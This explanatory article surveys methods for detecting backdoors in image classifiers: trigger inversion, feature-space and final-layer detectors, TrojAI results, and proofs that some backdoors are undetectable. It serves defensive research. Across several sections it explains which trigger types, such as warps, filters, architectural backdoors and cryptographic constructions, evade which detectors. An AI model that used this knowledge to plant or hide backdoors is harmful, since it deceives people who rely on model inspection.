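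Faintness is less of a problem for class visualisation, because the search will raise the overlay's contrast above the level the attacker used if the network responds more to a stronger version. However, the penalties and random shifts that remove speckle can also remove an overlay made of fine detail.

Natural objects are difficult for a different reason. A fork can appear at any angle and size, so triggered photographs contain the same kind of object but not the same pixels. Class visualisation only has to produce one fork that the network responds to. A mask search also needs only one fork that works when pasted, but it has to build that fork pixel by pixel, and a generator helps with this.

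Some triggers also depend on position or colour. Reese and colleagues describe TrojAI networks in which a polygon works only at the bottom left of the object, or only when it is red. A mask has a fixed position in the image, so it can't stay at the same spot on a traffic sign that appears somewhere else in each photograph. A search that finds the right shape in the wrong colour will also fail. The evaluators later added textures to their polygons to make them even harder to recover.

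### Why a warp or a filter has no picture to show

A patch is a fixed set of pixel values that an attacker can paste into any image. A filter or a warp is a rule for changing whatever image it receives. If a filter halves the amount of blue, a sky pixel with a blue value of 0.8 loses 0.4, while a pure red pixel loses nothing. The difference between the filtered image and the original therefore depends on where the original contains blue, and it changes with every photograph.

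With warping, the changes can even cancel out. Consider a row of four pixels and a warp that moves everything one place to the right, repeating the first pixel at the edge:

- (0, 0, 1, 1) becomes (0, 0, 0, 1), a change of (0, 0, −1, 0).
- (1, 1, 0, 0) becomes (1, 1, 1, 0), a change of (0, 0, +1, 0).

The average change is zero, so no single pattern added to both images reproduces the warp. The warp does not change a plain grey image. Even if class visualisation produced an image with traces of warping, the inspector would have no unwarped original to compare it with.

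The mask formula can represent a few filters. Fading every image towards one colour requires only a constant mask and a single-colour Δ. The formula cannot represent a sepia filter, because each new colour value depends on a mixture of the old red, green and blue values. Reese and colleagues call filter triggers "instagram-triggers" and note that they are difficult for methods designed to find compact patches. People may also struggle to identify them, since Casper and colleagues found that no method's pictures revealed their style triggers.

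An image-dependent trigger undermines trigger inversion more directly. The network may not respond to a pattern made for a different image, and then no fixed pattern has a high attack success rate. The network might still reduce all these image-specific patterns to a common internal signal, which an inspector could try to detect.

Filters and warps are also harder to use in the physical world. Reese and colleagues, writing about object detectors, point out that an attacker can attach a patch to a real object but would have to alter the entire scene to change the whole image. Someone who can edit the image file, such as a person uploading a photograph, doesn't face this obstacle.

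### Source classes, several triggers and ordinary features

A source-specific trigger works only together with features of its source class. The four-pixel classifier from earlier can represent this with a small change to the target logit:

S = n1 + n2 + 10 · ReLU(s + t − 1.5)

Here s is a feature of the source class and t is the trigger. The backdoor needs both, so a successful visualisation of "speed limit" might show parts of a stop sign along with the yellow square. Seeing the two together could be a useful clue, but any limit on the size of the pattern makes the combination harder to find.

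Trigger inversion has trouble finding a trigger that works on only one source class if it searches with images of every class. With 23 equally common classes, such a trigger works on one in 22 images from outside the target class, or less than 5 per cent, whereas Neural Cleanse requires 99 per cent. Searching each pair of source and target classes separately avoids this problem, but the inspector then needs images of each possible source class.

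The TrojAI evaluators put up to four triggers in one network, each with its own source and target class. In some networks, two triggers shared a source class but had different target classes. A method that searches each source-target pair can look for these triggers separately.

Several triggers for the same target class are harder to separate. Each search returns one pattern, so Wang and colleagues needed several rounds to disable the nine squares they had planted. The target class may still stand out after the first search, so an inspector could detect the backdoor without finding all of its triggers. Reese and colleagues nevertheless list this case among the limits of trigger inversion, possibly because a search can start between two triggers and settle on a mixture that works less well than either. Class visualisation has the same weakness, although adding a term that rewards differences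 between pictures may reveal a second trigger.

Reese and colleagues also say that trigger inversion can be less effective when a trigger is indistinguishable from benign patterns. The search may well find such a trigger, but as with the junco's beak, the inspector can't tell that anyone planted it. In one object-detection example, the evaluators placed the trigger in the middle of a roundabout, where it could be mistaken for public art.

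### Moving the search inside the network

Warped images share no pattern of pixels, but the network still assigns them all to the same class, so it must respond to something else they have in common. *Rethinking the Reverse-Engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) introduced FeatureRE, which looks for this common element in the network's features, the internal activity that the later layers use to choose a class.

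Suppose a network has three features. Two clean images have the values (2, 1, 0) and (0.5, 3, 0), and their warped versions have (2, 1, 4) and (0.5, 3, 4). The first two values still depend on what each photograph shows, but the third is 4 in both warped images. The warped images therefore lie on a plane, and the direction from the clean images to that plane, (0, 0, 1), is at right angles to the features that vary between the clean images.

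FeatureRE relies on this arrangement, which its designers observed in backdoored networks. With many features, the plane becomes a hyperplane, the equivalent in more dimensions. The method searches for this hyperplane while restricting changes to the input image. According to Reese and colleagues, tests on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet included both patch and warp triggers. FeatureRE's detection accuracy was 93 per cent, and repairing the networks cut the attack success rate to 0.26 per cent.

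UNICORN (2023), from the same TrojAI team, keeps the idea of pasting in a pattern but changes where the pasting happens. It can be written as

x′ = φ⁻¹((1 − m) · φ(x) + m · Δ)

The function φ translates the image into another description, and φ⁻¹ translates it back. If φ leaves the image unchanged, the formula is the same as Neural Cleanse's. If φ describes the image as a sum of waves, replacing one number, the strength of a single wave, changes the whole image. UNICORN learns φ along with the mask and the pattern instead of assuming a particular description. During this process, it also tries to keep the activity caused by the backdoor separate from the rest.

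Reese and colleagues report tests on nine network architectures and eight kinds of attack, using CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The recovered triggers worked on 95.6 per cent of images on average. This success rate is for backdoored networks, so it doesn't measure how often UNICORN tells a backdoored network from a clean one. A more flexible transformation also gives the search more ways to find a natural trigger in a clean network, so the comparison with clean networks matters even more than for patches.

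The inspector may not recognise what either method recovers. FeatureRE's direction is a list of numbers, and UNICORN's mask and pattern belong to a learned description whose parts may not correspond to anything with a name. The inspector can apply the recovered change to photographs and compare them with the originals. A sepia tint would be obvious, but a slight warp might be visible only when switching quickly between the two versions, and an optimised change might look like faint noise.

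### Source-specific triggers without any images

The need for source-class images is a serious problem for an inspector who has only the weights. Fu, Zhang and colleagues designed FreeEagle (2023) to detect complex backdoors, including source-specific ones, in this situation. FreeEagle cuts the network in the middle and adjusts artificial activations at the cut, instead of pixels, until they produce a high logit for one class. It does this for every class and then looks for outliers among the logits.

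Class visualisation can start halfway through the network, where it produces artificial internal activity for a class instead of an image. If the inspector has no photographs of stop signs, the artificial activity for "stop sign" can be used in their place. An unusually high "speed limit" score from that activity would suggest a connection between the two classes. The inspector learns which classes to examine, but not what the trigger looks like.

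In *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran several older methods on 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean networks. FreeEagle detected 38 per cent of the backdoored networks and wrongly flagged 12 per cent of the clean ones. FeatureRE detected 44 per cent and wrongly flagged 13 per cent, while Neural Cleanse detected 45 per cent and wrongly flagged 14 per cent. These detection rates are far below FeatureRE's reported accuracy of 93 per cent.

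The researchers were promoting their own detector, but they did retune Neural Cleanse's threshold for each combination of dataset and architecture. Their benchmark covers more architectures and attacks than most earlier tests, which may explain much of the difference. However, each of these backdoors sends images of every class to one target, so the benchmark does not test FreeEagle's main purpose.

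### Scores in the TrojAI image rounds

TrojAI gives a longer record of how trigger inversion performed on networks that the competing teams hadn't seen. Its image-classification rounds included patches, whole-image filters, and triggers that depended on source class, place or colour. In their final report from January 2026, Reese and colleagues give these AUCs for the teams' trigger inversion methods:

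| Round | Purdue | SRI | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 0.91 | – | – |
| August 2020 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| December 2020 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| February 2021 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| September 2022 | – | 0.86 | – |

The AUC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots the share of backdoored networks detected against the share of clean ones wrongly flagged as the detector's threshold changes. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored network scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. For example, if two backdoored networks score 0.9 and 0.4 and two clean ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the backdoored network scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

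An AUC of 0.91 means that the detector orders 91 per cent of pairs correctly, not that it is right 91 per cent of the time. AUC also doesn't measure whether the scores make sense as probabilities. TrojAI measured that with cross-entropy, the average of −log of the probability that the detector gave to the correct answer. A detector that always answers "50 per cent" gets 0.69. In August 2020, Indiana's detector ordered 71 per cent of pairs correctly but had a cross-entropy of 6.19, so it must sometimes have been extremely confident and wrong. The programme later made AUC its main measure so that poorly calibrated probabilities wouldn't dominate the results.

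The drop from 0.91 in June 2020 to 0.86 in September 2022 is weak evidence that the task became harder. The scores come from different teams, and each test set had only 100 to 288 networks. With half of them backdoored, an AUC near 0.9 has a standard error of roughly 0.02 to 0.03. SRI's own score fell from 0.93 to 0.86, which is harder to attribute to chance. Filters are unlikely to explain the fall, since Reese and colleagues describe the backdoored networks released for training in the September 2022 round as having patch triggers. That round did include vision transformers, a newer type of network that divides an image into pieces and relates them to one another.

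Each round's single AUC combines all its trigger types, so a detector could score well by finding nearly all the patches and few of the filters. It could also detect a backdoor through a substitute pattern that looks nothing like the trigger, so these scores don't measure how often an inspector would have seen the actual trigger.

Reese and colleagues conclude that trigger inversion assumes a consistent trigger that is small in the network's features. This is a looser condition than being small in pixels, because a filter that changes every pixel could still produce one compact internal signal. FeatureRE relies on this possibility.

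### Faint triggers in models built on CLIP

*CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) searches classifiers built on CLIP for faint triggers that cover the whole image. CLIP classifies a photograph by comparing its features with those of a phrase for each class. A company can adapt CLIP to a new task through prompt tuning, which leaves the model's two main networks unchanged and trains a small third network to adjust the phrases for each photograph.

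A backdoor in this small network can work even though the trigger hardly changes the photograph's features, because the network amplifies the slight difference and shifts the phrases so that the target class matches best. Methods that look for damage in CLIP's main networks will miss this backdoor because those networks are undamaged.

For each class c, CLIP-Inspector looks for a change δ that maximises

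average of [l_c(x + δ) − highest other score]

where l_c is the score for class c. No value in δ may exceed 4/255, or about 1.6 per cent of the pixel range. The average runs over 1,000 unlabelled photographs that don't belong to the classes under test. Because the objective is a gap between two scores, a pattern can succeed by raising the target or by lowering its strongest rival. On one attack, patterns found this way worked on 91 per cent of images, compared with 78 per cent when the search maximised the target score alone.

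The method then looks for a class whose pattern has an unusually high success rate and was unusually easy to find. Jindal and colleagues tested it on ten datasets, with one clean model and four backdoored models per dataset. The four triggers were an optimised faint pattern called BadCLIP, an overlay, a warp, and a faint trigger limited to a few pixels.

CLIP-Inspector classified 47 of the 50 models correctly, an accuracy of 94 per cent. Calling every model backdoored would have scored 80 per cent, because 40 of them had backdoors, so CLIP-Inspector's AUC of 0.973 is better evidence than its accuracy. Neural Cleanse had an AUC of 0.495, no better than guessing, and Pixel Backdoor, which limits the number of changed pixels, had 0.687. CLIP-Inspector missed two backdoored models and wrongly flagged one of the ten clean ones. All three mistakes were on datasets where the classes are hard to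 tell apart.

CLIP-Inspector also identified the right target class for all ten overlays, all ten few-pixel triggers, nine of the ten BadCLIP models and eight of the ten warps. The result for warps is surprising because no fixed δ can reproduce one, so the search must have found substitutes that activate the backdoor in another way. CLIP-Inspector can therefore detect triggers that it cannot reproduce, including overlays like the one that Tajalli and colleagues measured, whose largest change of 0.19 is about twelve times the limit on δ.

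The method produces a pattern that is almost invisible when added to a photograph. An inspector could amplify it, but this would help only if the pattern had a recognisable shape, and BadCLIP's own trigger is an optimised perturbation that doesn't depict anything. The pattern is more useful for repairing the models. After Jindal and colleagues retrained them on correctly labelled photographs with the recovered pattern added, the planted triggers' average success rate fell from 84 to 6 per cent, with almost no change in accuracy.

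CLIP-Inspector also detected an attack that teaches the model to ignore near-copies of its trigger, although the attack became less reliable, with its success rate falling to 64 per cent. The tests did not include semantic triggers, such as natural objects. Each search covered only 50 candidate classes, always including the real target. This took just under an hour on one powerful graphics processor, so searching 1,000 classes would take most of a day.

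### Reading the final layer without searching for a trigger

Yu and colleagues avoid the question of trigger type by examining only the weights of the final layer. Their detector, DFBScanner, starts from the fact that every trigger has to change the class that this layer chooses. If a trigger adds δ to an image's features f(x), the target class t beats another class j when

(w_t − w_j) · f(x) + (w_t − w_j) · δ + (b_t − b_j) > 0

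Here w is each class's weights and b is its bias, a constant that the layer adds to the logit. The first term is the ordinary evidence, which is negative for a picture of class j. The second is the trigger's contribution, and the third is any built-in preference for the target.

Suppose the ordinary evidence for the target class over its rival is −3, the biases are equal, and the trigger adds 4 in a direction where the target's weight is 0.5 higher than the rival's. The trigger contributes only 2, which is too little for the attack to work, so training has to change something. If the difference in weight rises to 1, the trigger contributes 4 and the attack works. Larger weights for one class may therefore reveal a backdoor, whether the trigger is a patch or a warp. In one network with an overlay trigger, the target class had the largest bias instead, which is why the researchers use many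 measurements.

DFBScanner calculates up to 62 such measurements for each class, including averages, spread and differences from other classes. It compares the resulting scores with those of known clean networks and flags a network that differs too much. The class with the highest score becomes the suspected target.

DFBScanner's main test covered MNIST, CIFAR-10, traffic signs and Tiny ImageNet, with 12 architectures and ten kinds of attack, including patches, overlays, warps and image-dependent triggers. On the smaller benchmark also used to test the older methods, DFBScanner detected 97.2 per cent of the backdoored networks and wrongly flagged 1.0 per cent of the clean ones. On the full set of 4,320 backdoored and 382 clean networks, it detected the same share of backdoored networks but wrongly flagged 4.2 per cent of the clean ones. Each check took about a thousandth of a second.

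DFBScanner needs no images, but it needs examples of other networks. The researchers used 160 clean and 864 backdoored networks to choose its settings. In a second test, they instead compared networks of the same design with each other, in groups containing up to three backdoored networks. With three per group, they found 51 of the 54 backdoored networks and raised no false alarms. This approach would suit a model repository better than a buyer with a single network of an unusual design.

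The detector misses most backdoors when an attacker keeps the final layer of a clean network and puts the backdoor in earlier layers. Detection then falls to 12 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 2.5 per cent on traffic signs, but the attack's success rate also drops by eight or nine percentage points.

DFBScanner's alarms are hard to check because it doesn't show the trigger. At its error rate on the full benchmark, scanning 10,000 models of which ten had backdoors would produce about 420 false alarms. An inspector could use its scores to choose which networks and classes to examine with a slower search, then test any recovered pattern on real images.

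### Why a faint trigger may be conspicuous inside the network

In an October 2026 study, Tajalli and colleagues measured the traces that ten attacks leave in the image, in the network's features, and in its weights and individual channels (the internal units that produce feature maps). They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They tried all ten attacks on ResNet-18, and most of them also on a second convolutional network and a small vision transformer.

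No single attack left the smallest traces in the image, the features and the weights. BppAttack, which slightly reduces the number of colour shades, left the faintest trigger in the image. Adap-Patch, a patch attack that tries to make triggered images resemble clean ones internally, left the smallest traces in the features. Grond, which limits its effect on individual channels, left the smallest traces in the weights.

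The researchers checked whether different measures ranked attacks in the same order across 76 combinations of attack, dataset and poisoning rate. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse. The average correlation was −0.09 between image and feature measures, and −0.28 between image and weight measures. A fainter trigger therefore doesn't generally make a backdoor harder to find inside the network, and may make it slightly easier.

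Even triggers of the same type can differ greatly in how strongly they affect a network's internal activity. On CIFAR-10, a patch planted by data poisoning and a patch planted by editing the weights both changed the image by about 13 in total, but the largest effect on a channel in the last convolutional layer was 3.9 for the first patch and 413 for the second. Someone inspecting internal activity would have a much better chance of finding the second.

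Weak backdoors complicate these comparisons, because a trigger that the network never learned also leaves few traces. Adap-Patch succeeded at least 60 per cent of the time in only two of its combinations, so its low ranking in the features rests on little evidence. Some faint triggers are hard to plant in certain networks. The warp worked on 98.5 per cent of CIFAR-10 images with ResNet-18 but only 22 per cent with the vision transformer, and BppAttack worked on 99.8 and 3.5 per cent respectively.

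These measurements require the trigger, so an inspector can't use them to check whether an unknown model has a backdoor, but they help to explain why detectors disagree. Tajalli and colleagues compared them with the results of ten defences, including Neural Cleanse, TABOR and FeatureRE. Results from methods that reconstruct an input trigger were most closely related to measures of traces in the image, while results from methods that repair the network were most closely related to measures of traces in its weights. No single measure predicted how an attack would perform against all ten defences.

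## What it means when no trigger shows up

An inspector who has searched every class and found nothing suspicious can truthfully report that the search found no trigger. The buyer wants to know whether there is one. A failed search is good evidence that there is no trigger only if the search would probably have succeeded had there been one, and that requires three things:

- **The search can express the trigger.** A search for small patches can't return a colour filter.
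- **The optimiser reaches it.** From a bad starting image, the search can end at ordinary features of the class.
- **The reader recognises it.** A person or a program has to notice the trigger among the results.

A trigger goes unnoticed if the search can't represent it, if the search doesn't find it, or if the inspector doesn't recognise it, and all three failures look the same to the inspector. The success rates of the three steps multiply. If a search can represent 90 per cent of the triggers that attackers use and finds 95 per cent of those, and the inspector recognises 94 per cent of the ones it finds, the method catches about 80 per cent of triggers.

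Some backdoors are built into the network's structure, for instance as an extra branch, rather than into its weights. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) surveys these attacks and reports that trigger inversion rarely deals with them. In one experiment it cites, researchers reset all the weights and retrained the network on clean ImageNet pictures. The structural backdoor still worked 96.2 per cent of the time, while an ordinary one fell below 2 per cent.

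An inspector can test both the optimiser and the person interpreting its images by planting a backdoor in a similar network, running the same search on it, and showing the results to someone who doesn't know the trigger. Denain and Steinhardt call this kind of test "counterauditing". If the search misses the planted trigger, a clean result on the suspect network means little. If the search finds it, the clean result is evidence against similar triggers, but not against other kinds.

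A clean result is therefore more useful when the report states the scope of the search. A buyer learns much more from "Twenty searches per class found no patch of up to 200 pixels that worked on more than 80 per cent of images" than from "no backdoor found".

### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose 10 per cent of models have a backdoor, and a method catches 80 per cent of the backdoored models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the clean ones. The middle column shows the results for 1,000 models. The last column differs only in that half of all backdoors are of kinds the method never catches, while it still catches 80 per cent of the rest.

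| | Method can catch every kind | Method never catches half of them |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored models flagged | 80 | 40 |
| Backdoored models missed | 20 | 60 |
| Clean models flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Clean models passed | 810 | 810 |
| Chance of a backdoor after a clean result | 20/830 = 2.4% | 60/870 = 6.9% |
| Chance of a backdoor after a flag | 80/170 = 47% | 40/130 = 31% |

The chance of a backdoor was 10 per cent before the inspection. A clean result cuts it by about three quarters in the first case but by less than a third in the second. In both cases, a flagged model is more likely to be clean than backdoored, because clean models are much more common and some of them contain natural triggers.

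Running the search again helps only if the first run missed a trigger by chance. If the second run succeeds or fails independently of the first, on both backdoored and clean models, two clean results leave a 0.5 per cent chance of a backdoor in the first case but 6.7 per cent in the second. The second figure is higher because 50 of the 60 missed backdoors are of kinds that the method can't catch, however often it runs. Even a perfect search for the other kinds would help little more, since a clean result would still leave a 50 in 860, or 5.8 per cent, chance of a backdoor.

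The inspector may not be able to tell from a benchmark which column applies. If the benchmark's designers planted only kinds of trigger that the method can detect, the method scores 80 per cent in both cases.

The chance that a model has a backdoor despite a clean result also depends on how common backdoors are. About half of the TrojAI models had one, and at that rate the chance would be 18 per cent after a clean result from the first method. If only one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, the chance would be about 0.02 per cent after a clean result and less than 1 per cent even after the method flagged the model. Nobody knows the true rate among models that people download or buy.

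### Abnormal networks that look normal

The six backdoored networks that Denain and Steinhardt compared with 12 normal ones were part of a larger test, which covered 24 abnormal networks of seven kinds. The table shows how many networks each method detected from 50 ordinary photographs, by the same rule as before:

| What was unusual (number of networks) | Guided Backprop | Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM | Caricatures |
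|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy noise on training images (3) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Training images redrawn in other styles (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Adversarial training (6) | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Backdoor (6) | 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Class number printed on training images (4) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Faces blurred in training images (1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One class left out of training (3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A fifth method, which multiplies the Guided Backprop and Grad-CAM maps together, did exactly as well as Grad-CAM alone.

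The methods did well on the first three kinds, but most of those networks were noticeably less accurate on ordinary test images, so a buyer could have spotted the problem without visualisations. No method detected more than seven of the other 14 networks.

The methods clearly failed on networks with a missing class. One network was trained without any photographs of backpacks and recognised none, yet every method rated it as normal. This is partly because 50 photographs drawn from 1,000 classes are unlikely to include a backpack, just as clean photographs don't include a trigger. However, the methods also struggled when Denain and Steinhardt used photographs of the missing classes and tested whether each method's pictures looked more abnormal for those photographs than for others. Only two of 33 combinations of method and class scored above 70 per cent, where guessing gives 50.

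Even the results for backdoors are less stable than they appear in the table. Denain and Steinhardt measured the distance between pictures in three ways. Depending on the measure, Guided Backprop detected four, one or five of the six backdoored networks, while caricatures detected six, five and six. The caricatures' success also came from averaging over seven layers. With the measure used in the table, two of those layers, each used alone, detected none of the six networks.

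Denain and Steinhardt deliberately made their test easy. Their normal networks differed only in the random numbers used in training, and half of the backdoor attacks poisoned 30 to 50 per cent of the training data. They therefore treat failing the test as strong evidence against a method, and passing it as only weak evidence in the method's favour. An inspector with one unfamiliar model and no normal networks for comparison would probably miss more.

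All five methods start from a given photograph. Denain and Steinhardt left methods that need no photograph, such as class visualisation, to later work.

### What a perfect picture could guarantee

Suppose the optimiser never failed, so that an inspector had the images with the highest and lowest possible scores for a class, along with both scores. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) asked how well the inspector could then predict the score f(x) of any other image x.

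There is a trivial answer that ignores the images. Someone who always guesses halfway between the two scores is never wrong by more than

(f_max − f_min) / 2

Geirhos and colleagues proved that no method of predicting f(x) from the two images can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general. For any network and any prediction method, there is another network with the same two images and the same two scores for which the prediction is wrong by at least this amount on some image. They also proved that the images can't guarantee a correct answer to the easier question of whether f(x) is closer to the highest score or the lowest.

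Two tiny classifiers show why. Each has one natural pixel n and one trigger pixel t, both between 0 and 1:

- Without a backdoor, the target score is 6n.
- With a backdoor, it is 6n or 5t, whichever is larger.

If the search breaks ties by choosing the darker image, it produces the same pictures for both classifiers. The highest score is 6, at n = 1 and t = 0, and the lowest is 0, when both pixels are dark. But when n = 0 and t = 1, the clean classifier's score is 0 and the backdoored classifier's is 5. If the strongest rival class has a score of 3, the trigger changes the backdoored classifier's prediction, but it appears in neither picture.

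Stronger assumptions about the network help little. The guarantee still fails if the score can only rise as pixels get brighter, or if the score is a weighted sum of two or more inputs. It holds for a weighted sum of a single input, or for a score that never changes. If the inspector knows a low enough limit on how fast the score can change, they can tell which extreme f(x) is closer to. An ordinary image classifier satisfies none of these assumptions.

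These theorems concern the worst case and don't estimate how often training produces two networks that look the same but behave differently. An inspector can also gather more than two images by limiting the size of the pattern or rewarding differences between images. With a size penalty of the right strength, a search on other images would find t in the backdoored classifier above.

The theorems do little to weaken a positive finding, because an inspector can paste the recovered pattern onto real images and measure its attack success rate, without relying on what the visualisation seemed to show. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to explore a network but not to confirm conclusions about it. By that advice, a visualisation that shows no trigger is not enough to confirm that the model has no backdoor.

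They also tested an ordinary image classifier, Inception-V1, to see whether a visualisation of a class activates the same units as photographs of that class. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the visualisation's activations were about as different from those of the class's photographs as the activations of other classes' photographs were. They conclude that such visualisations don't explain how the network processes natural images. This matters less to someone looking for a backdoor, because a trigger may well activate units that natural images don't.

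Geirhos and colleagues suggest either building networks with more restricted behaviour or no longer maximising activation. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) took the second approach in *VITAL*, a method that adjusts an image until the activity it causes in several layers has a similar distribution to the activity caused by real reference images. For a class, the reference images are random photographs of that class. Görgün and colleagues report that people found the resulting images easier to understand than those from earlier methods.

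This could make backdoor inspection less effective because, as with Tagade and Rumbelow's prototypes, matching the activity of clean photographs may filter out the trigger. *Feature Accentuation* (2024), which describes how to exaggerate features in real photographs, warns that realistic images don't guarantee good explanations. It adds that revealing a spurious feature may require an image that departs from the original photograph, which can conflict with the penalties that keep images realistic.

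A model's maker can also manipulate what visualisations show, or weaken the signals that trigger inversion relies on. Finding no trigger is therefore weaker evidence that the model is clean when the maker is the suspect.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Some backdoors can escape inspection altogether. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a model can contain a backdoor that no efficient algorithm can use to tell it from an honestly trained model noticeably better than by guessing. Whoever trains the model keeps a secret key, which lets them slightly change any input so that the model gives a different output.

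The result takes two forms, depending on what the inspector has:

| Inspector's access | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Can only run the model on chosen inputs | Any classifier | Secure digital signatures exist |
| Has all the weights and the training data | Networks built on random Fourier features | Continuous Learning With Errors, a problem related to lattices, is hard to solve |
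| Has all the weights and the training data | Random ReLU networks with one hidden layer | Sparse PCA, finding a faint pattern in a few of many variables, is hard to solve |

Someone who synthesises triggers has access to the model's weights, so the last two rows matter most. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that these results from the 2022 work apply only to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution.

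*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended the result to deep networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much. Networks with and without the backdoor are then so similar statistically that even an inspector with unlimited computing power would have only a small advantage over guessing. This backdoor lets its maker turn any input into a distant one with almost the same output, whereas a trigger sends many images to a chosen class. Bogdanov and colleagues also mention two other constructions from 2026 that target more practical image classifiers, under different assumptions and with weaker notions of undetectability.

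Looking for visible triggers is still worthwhile, because these results show only that some backdoors are undetectable. To trigger the 2022 backdoor, an attacker must use the secret key to compute a small change for each input. But someone who wants to fool a passing car with a yellow sticky note needs the network to respond to one fixed pattern under many conditions, and a search could find that pattern.

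The attacker also needs control over how the model is made. In the white-box constructions of 2022, the attacker runs the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data but tampers with its random numbers. Someone who can only add doctored photographs to a training set can't do this, and Goldwasser and colleagues think data poisoning would probably be detectable.

Kaneko (2026) gives a more formal reason in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. If an attacker uses only the labels of poisoned examples to teach a network which inputs count as triggered, the training procedure has to learn that rule from the examples. Anyone with as many labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn the rule too, so the attacker can't plant a rule that is too hard for a defender to learn this way.

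Kaneko tested this on four language models, using sequences of 16 numbers. When the secret rule depended on the number at one position, the attacker's models identified triggered inputs with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and the defender's models reached 85 to 93 per cent. Both sides' models were right about 50 per cent of the time, no better than guessing, when the rule was a hard one involving all 16 numbers.

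The proof implies that a poisoner can't get the cryptographic protection available to someone who controls the whole training process. It doesn't give an inspector a way to find an unknown trigger, because the defender in the proof already has labelled examples of triggered inputs, which the inspector of a finished image classifier lacks. The proof also concerns reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists.

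In the worked example, the undetectable backdoors count among the kinds the method never catches. Their share depends on who made the model and what that person could control, so a buyer can learn more about that share from the model's history than from another search. Goldwasser and colleagues also suggest protections that don't require detection, such as adding random noise to each input before classification. This works only if the defender knows roughly how large the attacker's changes to the input are, and an attacker who knows about the noise in advance can prepare for it.
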